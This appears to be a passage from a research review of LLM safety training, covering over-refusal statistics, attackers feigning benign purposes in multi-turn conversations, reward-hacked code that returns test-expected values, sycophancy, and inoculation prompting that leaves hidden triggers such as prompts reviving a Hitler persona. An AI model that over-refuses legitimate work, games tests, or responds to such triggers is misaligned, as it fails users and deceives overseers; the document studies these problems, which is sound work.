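Some of the over-refusal on Qwen3 came from the instructions, not training. Telling the untrained model to write an assessment and a decision raised its average safety to 71.8% and its refusals on XSB to 37.9%. This accounted for just over half of the eventual increase in each. On Llama, the same instructions had only a small effect on either.

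Ma and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time. Removing the assessment reduced safety much less than removing the decision did and mainly increased over-refusal, so the assessment seems to help the model decide more accurately. When they trained the model only on the text up to the decision, not on the reply, it resisted attacks better but refused harmless requests somewhat more often.

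Adding a larger share of harmless conversations helped only slightly, probably because they were everyday dialogues that seldom touched on alarming subjects.

### Attacks are rare

Even a modest rise in over-refusal can affect many people, because most users are not attackers. Suppose a chatbot has a million conversations, including 1,000 attacks and 20,000 legitimate requests that look borderline (both counts are invented). Assume that Qwen3's average safety before and after self-reward training applies to the attacks, and that its XSTest refusal rates before and after training apply to the borderline requests.

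| | Untrained | Trained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks stopped, out of 1,000 | 461 | 934 | +473 |
| Borderline requests refused, out of 20,000 | 1,440 | 5,280 | +3,840 |

The number of legitimate requests refused for each additional attack stopped is

(20,000 / 1,000) × (0.192 / 0.473) ≈ 8

where 0.192 is the rise in the refusal rate and 0.473 the rise in safety. With the XSB figures, the trained model refuses 8,240 more legitimate requests, or about 17 for each attack. The trained model is better at telling the two groups apart, yet a smaller share of its refusals go to attackers, 15% compared with 24% before training. It refuses far more often, and most of the people it could refuse are innocent.

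Refusing eight questions may be justified to stop someone from building a weapon, but not to stop someone from learning to pick a lock. A developer could reasonably want a stricter model for some subjects than for others.

The example leaves out the other 979,000 conversations. If training made the model refuse one in a thousand of those, it would add 979 refusals.

Refusal rates on over-refusal benchmarks are a poor guide to refusal rates in ordinary use, because the people who build these benchmarks choose prompts that are likely to cause mistakes. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (Yuan, Nie and colleagues, 2025) describes building XSB from prompts that use alarming words for harmless things, such as "strangling" a tangle of Christmas lights. Other prompts ask for the private details of fictional characters. Few real users ask such things, and a model's refusal rate on them could be well above or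 below its rate on a nurse's questions about medicines.

Refusal rates also depend on who measures them. Yuan and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B complied with 91.6% of XSB's harmless prompts, so it refused at most 8.4%. Ma and colleagues reported a refusal rate of 30.0% for the instruction-tuned version of that model on the same test.

XSTest and XSB use single messages, so they do not show what happens to a legitimate user partway through a long conversation. Yuan and colleagues made a multi-turn version with 30 scenarios, such as a magical world or a class debate, each followed by 20 requests that are harmless in that setting. Over the conversations, the average rate of full compliance fell from 70% to 56% for DeepSeek-R1 and from just under 40% to 27% for Qwen2-VL. But the test software included the scenario only at the first turn, and on later turns it kept only the model's last four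 replies. By the end, a model may have refused because it no longer had the scenario that made the request harmless.

### Does it help to explain?

A refusal does less harm if the user can get help after explaining the request. Zheng, Morgan and colleagues (2026), in *Useless but Safe?*, tested whether explaining works, using 398 requests that seem harmful but have a harmless purpose. One request was about imitating a celebrity on social media, and the user wanted it for a marketing course. A language model played the user in 5,970 conversations, following set patterns. In some conversations the user explained the purpose, and in others the user only protested, reworded the request or made small talk.

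For each purpose, the researchers drew up a checklist of the harmless information the user needed, with about 18 items on average. They measured how much of it each of 14 models supplied. They also counted the conversations with at least one harmful reply, as judged by another model. These are the results for five of the models:

| Model | Information supplied, first reply | Purpose stated at the start | Purpose explained later | Harmful, first reply | Harmful, purpose explained later |
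|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.2% | 45.9% | 49.9% | 7.9% | 12.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 31.4% | 63.2% | 65.4% | 4.3% | 22.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 10.5% | 25.2% | 52.5% | 5.6% | 28.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.2% | 52.1% | 57.4% | 18.1% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 30.6% | 70.7% | 75.2% | 9.4% | 65.0% |

All 14 models recovered when users explained their purpose. Thirteen supplied more information over the whole conversation than when the user stated the purpose at the start. Zheng and colleagues interpret this as evidence that building up context over several turns works better than stating the purpose at once. But the comparison favors the conversation, because the model has several replies in which to cover the checklist instead of one. A better comparison is between users who explained and users who never did. After the first reply, the amount of information rose by 24 to 51 percentage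 points for users who explained and by 5 to 20 points for those who didn't.

How a user responds to a refusal also affects how much help the model gives. Replies to a message that explained the purpose covered 16.4 points more of the checklist than a model's average reply. When the user only complained about the refusal, the reply covered 7.1 points less than average and was no safer.

These figures are encouraging for the nurse and the novelist, but all the simulated users were honest. An attacker can give the same explanation as an honest user, and the model usually can't check it. The attacks behind Red Queen Guard did this by presenting a harmful goal as an attempt to protect someone.

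An explanation is evidence of good intentions only if honest users offer one more often than attackers do. In the invented example above, there are 20 legitimate borderline requests for every attack. If every attacker gives an explanation but only half of the legitimate users do, the ratio among requests with an explanation falls to 10 to one. An explanation would then make a user slightly more suspect, even though most people who give one are telling the truth.

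The rise in harmful replies suggests how much an attacker might gain, though some of it comes from having more replies, any of which might be harmful. On a five-point scale, GPT-5.4's worst harm score per conversation rose by 0.7 points when the user never explained and by 1.3 when the user did. Conversations that began with a flat refusal ended with about the same harm scores as those that began with help.

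A model can let a user's explanation change which information it provides without trusting that explanation. If the user claims to be a nurse, the model can describe the signs of an overdose and how to get help, which is safe even if the claim is false. It does not have to return to the original request. The results fit this approach. Harm scores rose by 0.32 points above the model's average when users explained their purpose without asking again, and by 0.84 points when they also repeated the request. The replies to repeated requests were no more useful.

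Zheng and colleagues tested ordinary chat models. We do not know whether a model trained to resist manipulation would still respond to an honest explanation, because the harmless requests in Ma and colleagues' tests did not allow for one.

### Harmless examples that resemble attacks

In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) trace over-refusal to the harmless parts of harmful training examples. For example, a request for help making a video with fake customer reviews includes the polite phrase "Can you help me" and the ordinary task of making a video. If training pairs the whole message with a refusal, the model can learn to associate those harmless parts with refusing.

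Researchers had GPT-4o remove the harmful content from each training request and keep everything else. They took a version of Llama 3 8B whose safety training had been removed and trained it to refuse the original requests, with no harmless examples in the training data. The model then refused every one of the cleaned-up requests.

Xue and colleagues next used 248 cleaned-up requests with helpful answers as the harmless part of the training data. They compared this with about 22,000 general instructions from Alpaca, a common training set.

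| Test of the Llama 3 model | No safety training | Safety training with 22,000 general examples | Safety training with 248 matched examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests answered (SorryBench) | 85.7% | 1.4% | 8.0% |
| Everyday requests refused (Koala) | 5.0% | 57.2% | 21.1% |
| School math problems refused (GSM8K) | 0% | 95.8% | 1.0% |
| Harmless requests that look harmful refused (OR-Bench) | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |

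The matched examples did far better with about 1% of the data. The comparison probably exaggerates their advantage, because a model that refuses nearly all school math problems is an unusually bad baseline. The researchers also detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", which can miscount replies. The conflict remained, since the model answered harmful requests more often and still refused most of the hard harmless ones.

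The examples need to be close matches. When Xue and colleagues loosened the wording of the cleaned-up requests and dropped some details, refusals of everyday requests rose from 21.1% to 54.6%, while the share of harmful requests answered fell from 8.0% to 3.5%.

*TRACE* applies the same idea to conversations by taking harmless prompts that models often refuse and writing up to three earlier turns that escalate toward each one. Escalation then appears in both the harmful and the harmless training data, so the model can't treat it as proof of bad intent. These conversations should suit a defense against gradual manipulation better than the everyday dialogues Ma and colleagues used.

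Harmless training examples can use the same disguises as attacks. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses harmless requests wrapped in role-play or hypothetical stories. For each request, the researchers sample four replies from the model and train it on one that did not refuse. Their 8B model refused these requests only 17.5% of the time, so it could supply most of its own training targets.

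### Safe alternatives

A model can also avoid the choice between helping and refusing. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe how OpenAI trained GPT-5 to judge whether its answer would be safe, with less weight on guessing what the user intends. The model learns to answer fully, to give general guidance without dangerous detail, or to refuse and suggest something else. In RL, the reward for a reply is

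r = h × s

where h is how helpful the reply is and s is how well it follows the safety policy, both from 0 to 1. Suppose a complete but dangerous answer has h = 1 and s = 0, a bare refusal has h = 0.1 and s = 1, and a refusal with a useful alternative has h = 0.6 and s = 1. Their rewards are 0, 0.1 and 0.6, so training favors the alternative. Helpfulness includes supporting the user's wider goals, which is why a refusal can earn anything at all.

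The researchers compared this with refusal training on two otherwise identical models, using about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT use. The model trained with the new method was safer when the user's intent was unclear and about equally safe otherwise. Outside reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, rated 90% of its replies safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found its reply more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%.

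Legitimate users gained less than one might infer from these figures. On OpenAI's four-point scale, helpfulness rose by more than a point for malicious requests but only slightly for harmless and ambiguous ones. The scale gives a bare refusal the lowest score, so adding any relevant advice to a refusal raises the score.

General guidance can also be less safe than it looks. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on harmless, ambiguous and malicious versions of 115 tasks. On the ambiguous versions, a judge model rated 58% of the general answers unsafe, compared with 52% of the direct answers. General answers often still revealed a useful mechanism or weak point. When a model turned the request into a safer task and answered that in detail, only 19% of the answers were rated unsafe. The models chose how to respond, so they may have given general answers to the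 riskiest prompts, but the gap between 58% and 19% is large enough to favor changing the task over giving a general answer.

Uppaal and colleagues also went back to the ambiguous prompts that had drawn unsafe answers and asked each model what kind of answer would be appropriate. GPT-5.4 often identified a limited answer as appropriate, even though it hadn't given one. Having the model write down a decision before it answers, as in *ShallowDefend*, might help with this kind of failure.

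Both studies judged individual replies. In a gradual attack, several general answers could each be safe but harmful together, so the judge would need to consider everything the model has already provided.

Developers may be able to get a model to offer safe alternatives without further training. *ALTSTEER* (Kwon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) adjusts a model's internal activations as it writes, pushing it toward refusal at the start of the reply and increasingly toward an explanation and a safe suggestion. The paper reports more constructive replies to harmful requests with little loss on ordinary ones.

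### Reasons instead of stock refusals

Most refusals in safety training data begin with a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" and then give a reason. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, suspected that this phrase causes many false refusals. Because the phrase doesn't vary with the request, a model can learn to produce it whenever it sees an alarming word.

They trained four small models on 1,024 general examples and 256 harmful requests, changing only how the replies to the harmful requests were written. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

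| Reply to harmful requests in training | Harmless requests answered, XSTest | Harmless requests answered, OKTest | Harmful requests answered, AdvBench | Harmful requests answered, MaliciousInstruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock phrase, then reason | 39% | 41% | 2% | 2% |
| Reason, then stock phrase | 60% | 54% | 2% | 4% |
| Reason only | 71% | 60% | 2% | 6% |
| Reason that names the requested act | 80% | 72% | 4% | 5% |

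Moving the stock phrase to the end helped a lot, and removing it helped more. Reasons worked best when they named the act, such as counterfeiting money, instead of just calling "this kind of behavior" illegal. As a result, the model answered slightly more of the harmful requests. On four sets of single-message attacks, the attacks succeeded 20% of the time against the reason-only version and 21% against the standard version.

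This agrees with Ma and colleagues' finding that over-refusal rose when they removed the assessment of the user's intent. In both studies, models made fewer false refusals when they gave reasons before refusing or in place of a stock refusal. The change also takes little work, since a developer can rewrite existing training data.

It remains unclear whether training on reasons holds up against a persistent user, because Kim and Kim tested single messages and a reason gives a manipulative user something to argue with. If the model says it won't describe a procedure because the procedure is dangerous, the user may then claim to have the right training and equipment. A developer who trains on reasons would need to include conversations in which the user disputes them, along with harmless ones in which the user's answer actually removes the concern.

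## Is inoculation prompting the same thing, and does it help here?

Despite its name, inoculation prompting is nearly the opposite of inoculation-style training. It is meant for developers whose training data teaches a model both something useful and something bad. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) and Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) each described it that October in a paper titled *Inoculation Prompting*.

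In one experiment, Wichers and colleagues used Python problems that each came with a test, paired with solutions that cheated by returning the value the test expected. A model trained on these solutions learns to cheat as well as to write Python. The researchers kept the solutions unchanged but added an instruction to each training prompt, asking for code that passes the given test and fails on everything else. When they removed the instruction after training, the model cheated less and solved more problems than one trained on the same solutions without it.

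| | Inoculation-style training | Inoculation prompting |
|---|---|---|
| What the model sees in training | A user's attempt to manipulate it | An instruction to behave badly |
| Response that training makes more likely | A good one, such as a refusal or a correct fact | The bad one already in the data |
| What happens in use | Real users may make similar attempts | The developer leaves the instruction out |
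| Threat | Pressure from users | Bad habits picked up from flawed data |

Under inoculation prompting, the model practices following a bad instruction. In McGuire's terms, the model is exposed to the attack without the refutation. So there is little reason to expect this training to make a model more resistant to manipulation, and some reason to worry that it makes the model less resistant.

### What the experiments found

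Wichers and colleagues tested three other kinds of flawed data: restaurant reviews that had high scores whenever they mentioned ambiance, arithmetic problems in which the user was always right, and toxic replies from Reddit. In all four settings, the method reduced the unwanted behavior and kept most of the useful learning. Unrelated instructions, such as one not to write C#, were much less effective, so the benefit does not come simply from changing the prompt after training.

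The arithmetic experiment is closest to this subject. Gemma 2B learned to confirm wrong answers too, as Africa and Mani's models did after similar training. Telling the model during training to behave as if the user's solution was correct reduced this sycophancy, both on the original type of problem and on others. But much of the benefit disappeared when the researchers changed "behave" to "respond" in that instruction.

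Tan, Woodruff and colleagues showed how selective the method can be. They trained GPT-4.1 on Spanish answers written in capital letters, with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish." Without the instruction, the model answered new questions in English but still often used capitals.

They also applied the method to emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behavior starts to misbehave much more widely. Models trained to write insecure code, for example, may also praise Nazis or give dangerous medical advice. Adding the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" during training almost eliminated the wider misbehavior, though the models still wrote insecure code. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that a strong inoculation prompt reduced emergent misalignment in three 6.9-billion-parameter models from about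 7% of answers to 0.2–0.3%.

Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) report in *Inoculation Adapters* that Anthropic has used the method in its production RL, where it cut emergent misalignment by 75–90%. They also warn that, because the model writes its own responses in RL, an instruction to behave badly can lead it to try bad strategies it otherwise wouldn't.

### Why it might work

The inventors of inoculation prompting think it works because the instruction leaves the model less to learn. In SFT, a token that the model already expects adds little to the loss. If the instruction alone makes the model cheat, the model already expects a cheating solution, so training on one changes the weights little. This fits Wichers and colleagues' finding that the instructions that elicited the most bad behavior before training usually gave the best protection. The correlation was between 0.57 and 0.90 in four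 of five cases. The fifth case was a base model that did not follow the instructions at all.

In the online discussion *Inoculation prompting*, a member of Wichers and colleagues' project later suggested a variation in which the instruction makes the model behave worse than the behavior in the training data, so fitting the data doesn't require strengthening a bad persona. That could explain why an instruction to be evil also works on data that is not evil. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues found that training on odd tastes in art and music caused some emergent misalignment, and that the same "malicious, evil" prompt reduced it.

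Riché and Warncke, in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, offer an explanation less favorable to inoculation prompting. If every bad example comes with the same instruction, the model may learn to behave badly only when that instruction is present. They call this conditionalization, and it can affect good behavior too. When they varied the wording of the instruction during training, both the useful and the bad behavior appeared more often in ordinary use.

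The difference between the two accounts matters for safety because a manipulator can't bring out a bad behavior the model never learned, but a model that learned it as a response to certain words can still show it when someone uses them.

Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, tried to find out what happens during training. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on malicious replies, using either inoculation prompts or preventative steering, which adds a vector for the bad trait to the model's activations during training and removes it afterwards. To get this vector, v, they subtracted the model's average activations on harmless replies from its average activations on malicious ones. They then measured whether training pushed the activations, h, in that direction:

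C = cos(−∂L/∂h, v)

L is the training loss, and −∂L/∂h is the direction in which changing the activations h would reduce the loss fastest. Training pushes the model toward malice when C is positive and away from it when C is negative. The researchers measured C and the loss before training, and a judge model scored malice from 0 to 100 afterwards.

| Added during training | C | Average loss per token on malicious replies | Malice after training |
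|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0122 | 3.703 | 91.7 |
| Neutral prompts | 0.0145 | 3.831 | about 87 |
| Inoculation prompts | 0.0023 | 3.358 | 31.6 |
| Preventative steering | −0.0214 | 3.968 | 33.3 |

Inoculation prompts removed most of the push toward malice, while steering reversed it. The prompts also lowered the loss by 0.345, which makes each token about 1.4 times as likely on average (e^0.345 ≈ 1.4). This supports the idea that the instruction leaves the model less to learn.

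But the change in C is probably not what protects the model. In a shorter training run, Grant and colleagues removed the part of the gradient along v. The model still became as malicious as before without inoculation prompts (89.6, compared with 90.0) and stayed just as harmless with them (1.1, compared with 1.2). Reversing the push, so that it pointed away from malice throughout training, did reduce the score to 0.5.

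The results with neutral prompts suggest that conditionalization isn't the whole explanation. If the model only needed a cue to associate with malice, a neutral sentence should have worked about as well as an instruction to be evil. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* likewise reports that some protection remained even when the inoculation prompt was present at test time. But Grant and colleagues also found signs of conditionalization, since most of the malice that remained after inoculation disappeared when the test used a different system prompt from training. Both processes probably contribute, in proportions that depend on the data and the prompt.

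### Prevention without a cure

Grant and colleagues also applied both methods to models that were already malicious. Compared with ordinary continued training on the same data, preventative steering lowered the worst model's malice score by 61 points and inoculation prompting lowered it by 0.7. They had drawn each inoculation prompt at random from a set of three. A single fixed prompt worked better, but it lowered a milder model's score only from 34.3 to about 26.

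This limits what inoculation prompting can do about gradual manipulation. Ordinary chat models already give in to persistent users, and a method that mainly stops a model from learning new bad behaviors will not remove that weakness.

Inoculation prompting could keep later fine-tuning from making a model easier to manipulate, provided someone knows in advance which habit to guard against. Developers often fine-tune on conversations in which an assistant agrees too readily, and their customers may do so without noticing. When Grant and colleagues trained a model on sycophantic replies, its sycophancy score reached 94.1 out of 100. When the training included a single fixed inoculation prompt, the score averaged 5.6.

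### When a user asks for the behavior

Wichers and colleagues checked whether their trained models had become more obedient to bad instructions. Inoculation prompting made two of the six models they tested more likely to do the unwanted thing on request. They also gave several models harmful prompts from the StrongREJECT collection. Qwen2.5-7B complied more often after inoculation prompting than after ordinary training on the same cheating code. Qwen2-7B and Mixtral complied slightly less often, and the models trained on toxic Reddit replies showed no significant difference. These tests used single requests, so they do not measure how the models would respond to a request that builds up over several turns.

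A user may not even have to ask. In *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), some of the training data gave the model the persona of Hitler through 90 questions with answers that matched his biography, such as Wagner as his favorite composer. GPT-4.1 trained on this data gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time when asked in the same format. The researchers then trained ten models with the system prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character."

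The inoculation worked in nine of the ten models, which almost never claimed to be Hitler without a system prompt. With the training prompt restored, they claimed to be Hitler nearly every time. An instruction never to adopt unexpected characters also brought the persona back. The prompt "When roleplaying, be funny!" did so at rates ranging from zero in some models to 90% in others. When a different inoculation prompt was used in training, only close variants of it brought the persona back, so a developer cannot easily predict how many triggers a given prompt will leave.

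Most of these triggers were system prompts, which ordinary chatbot users cannot write. Dubiński and colleagues also tested a trigger in the user's message. GPT-4.1 had learned to write insecure code from examples in which the user gave a legitimate reason, such as teaching a class on security. The model gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. When the user added mentions of class materials and legitimate purposes to the same questions, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned. The rate for GPT-4o, trained on the same data, was only 0.3%.

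Claiming a good purpose is also one of the most common disguises in multi-turn attacks, and Red Queen Guard's training data consisted almost entirely of examples of it. An attacker who tries one innocent explanation after another could hit such a trigger by accident. Wei and colleagues' work on shortened attacks suggests that attackers often use extra turns to find wording that works, and more wordings work on a model with more triggers.

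### Narrowing the triggers

Stratified inoculation prompting tries to show the model where the bad behavior does not belong. Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues point out in *Don't Inoculate Everything* that when every training example carries the same instruction, the model sees no examples of how to behave without it. Their method takes the examples that a classifier labels clean with high confidence and pairs them with varied prompts, including ordinary ones and direct negations of the inoculation prompt. All other examples keep the inoculation prompt.

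In the main experiments, 250 distinct clean examples, repeated to fill a quarter of the 5,000-example training set, were enough to prevent leakage. Across five settings, the bad behavior appeared under unrelated or similar-looking prompts no more often than in models trained only on clean data. The method depends on keeping bad examples out of the clean set. Mixing them in quickly brought the leakage back, while treating clean examples as bad did little harm.

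The exact inoculation prompt still triggers the bad behavior. Dymkiewicz and colleagues tried two ways of limiting this. In one, they added a password to the prompt for bad examples and trained the model to behave well without the password, so that a developer could block it after deployment. The bad behavior then appeared mostly with the correct password, although in some settings adding the password to a neutral prompt was enough to bring out some of it.

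Pairing the inoculation prompt with some good responses made it much less effective as a trigger. Using rephrased versions of the prompt instead sharply reduced the bad behavior when someone requested it in new words, but left the original prompt as effective a trigger as before.

This second remedy is a form of inoculation-style training, since the model sees a request for bad behavior and learns to answer it well. Wichers and colleagues similarly propose adding examples in which the model refuses harmful instructions. In both cases, protection against a user who asks for the behavior comes from training on good responses to such requests, which standard inoculation prompting leaves out.

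### Replacing the prompt with removable weights

Riché and colleagues replace the prompt with an adapter, a small set of added weights, which they first train to show the bad behavior. They keep this adapter attached and fixed while a second adapter learns from the flawed data, then discard the first. Because the bad examples never came with an instruction, users have none to imitate.

The comparison between inoculation prompting and adapters covered three settings where inoculation prompting was known to leave triggers. After inoculation prompting, the bad behavior returned under prompts that negated the original instruction, copied its structure, shared its keywords or mentioned the subject of the training data. The basic adapter added no such triggers, but it retained less of the useful behavior than inoculation prompting did. Two versions that adjust the adapter's strength as the model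 reads kept more of it but let some triggers back in. On average over nine settings, adapters offered a better balance than the alternatives, but the margins of error were too wide to show by how much.

Adapters also work where an instruction can't produce the bad behavior. A safety-trained model refuses to write hate speech even when an inoculation prompt asks for it, so the prompt does not explain the hate speech in the training data. Inoculation prompting failed to stop the model from learning to write hate speech, while the adapters succeeded. Inoculation prompting is therefore least useful for behaviors a model already refuses, which are usually what multi-turn attackers want.

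Riché and colleagues were also the only ones to use long conversations. An automated auditor held 20 conversations of ten turns with each model and looked for messages that drew harmful replies. The researchers pooled the 50 worst messages from each model and tested every model on the full set. The basic adapter and one of the two adjustable versions did no worse than the model had before training. Because the comparison used these messages instead of whole conversations, it tested for hidden triggers, not resistance to pressure that builds up.

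### A proposal for medical models

Van der Linden, one of the psychologists behind *Bad News*, and Kyrychenko have recommended inoculation prompting to immunize medical models against misinformation. Their 2026 commentary in *The Lancet Digital Health* accompanied a study of how models handle false medical claims. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* reports that models can repeat such claims from realistic hospital notes or health discussions on social media.

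HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren't immune to medical misinformation* quotes the proposal. A developer would add a system prompt telling the model to produce misinformation, then fine-tune it on false health claims. Van der Linden and Kyrychenko expect this to improve the model's understanding of health misinformation, so that it answers more truthfully or pushes back on false claims when later prompted to be helpful. Model immunization also uses false claims, but it trains the model to correct them rather than produce them.

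The experiments support a narrower use than the commentary proposes. If a medical dataset already contains errors that nobody can filter out, an inoculation prompt could help keep the model from repeating them. The commentary recommends adding false claims on purpose, which is justified only if the model ends up better than it would have been without them. Most of the experiments compare an inoculated model with one trained on the same bad data without the prompt, which is a much easier standard to meet.

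Comparisons with the original model are less encouraging. Grant and colleagues found that training with inoculation prompts shifted their model's activations slightly toward malice, though less than training without the prompts did. Wichers and colleagues' coding model improved on its starting point, but they attribute the improvement to what it had learned about Python syntax and following instructions.

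Dubiński and colleagues ran the experiment closest to the proposal. They trained GPT-4.1 to give confident wrong answers to 6,000 trivia questions, under a system prompt that asked for wrong answers to trivia and truthful help with everything else. They then asked it general questions meant to reveal misalignment. With the training prompt in place, about 22% of replies were misaligned when another model had written the wrong answers, and about 12% when GPT-4.1 had written them itself. The model trained on its own wrong answers showed no misalignment under a prompt asking for right answers. Using a model's own falsehoods therefore seems safer, although it did not reliably help Qwen3-32B. The researchers did not test whether any model got better at spotting false claims made by someone else, which is the benefit the commentary predicts.

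*Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* (2026) gives more direct evidence on pushing back. It points out that a model facing a false claim has to reject it and give the right answer, not just agree less often. On a version of the arithmetic test rebuilt to prevent shortcuts, inoculation prompting rarely led to a genuine correction.

A medical model trained as the commentary suggests might therefore be no better at correcting patients, and it would have practiced writing health misinformation on request. A developer with a collection of false health claims could instead pair each one with a correction, as Raza and colleagues did, and add true claims for the model to accept. That would directly train the response van der Linden and Kyrychenko hope for.
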